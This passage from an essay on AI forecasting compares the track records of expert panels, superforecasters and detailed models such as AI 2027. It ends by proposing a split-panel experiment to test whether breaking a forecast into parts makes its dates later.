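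People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three AI Futures Project staff members ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They forecast the next year well, but they answered with single numbers, and their models were not tested.

Expert panels have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts from late 2025 for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the experts expected. That is weak evidence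 about the panel's accuracy, but the panel made a similar mistake on a broader measure. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the best time horizon for 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, later than the 2050 given the year before. Todd's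 early forecasts were too slow, by Todd's account, largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and they often fell halfway between that trend and the older one.

AI 2027 has a better record, though it erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so 12 months of predicted progress took about 18 months. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and in August 2026 revised it to between 70% and 90%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. By November, the estimated speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

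This is some evidence that people who modeled AI progress in detail did better than panels who gave quick overall judgments. But the modelers also follow AI more closely than most panelists, and they expected rapid progress before they built the models. Some direct forecasters did well too. The survey's median was almost exactly right about two of the five benchmarks.

### Has anyone asked the same people both ways?

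None of these records compares forecasts built from parts with direct forecasts by the same people under controlled conditions. The few cases in which authors report both a model's forecast and their own overall judgment come closest, but the authors usually knew the model's forecast before giving their own.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament (XPT) allows a partial comparison. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, examined what the answers of the tournament's 169 forecasters implied about when advanced AI would arrive. The tournament also asked for inputs to Cotra's model, so an analyst can run the model on a group's answers and compare the result with the group's overall forecasts. But the forecasters didn't choose the model's structure, so a gap could mean that they reject that structure, not that splitting the question biased them.

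METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey that asked 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how AI would affect the pace of progress and society if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. A chain needs conditional forecasts like these. To test the chain, the organizers would also have to ask how likely each result is, and ask a random half of the participants for the overall probability first.

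Forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons could show within a year or two whether splitting a question into parts makes forecast dates later, and whether the later dates are more accurate. For example, an organizer could ask half of a panel when the 80% time horizon will reach eight hours, and the other half for the present horizon and its doubling time. Several dozen such questions would be enough.
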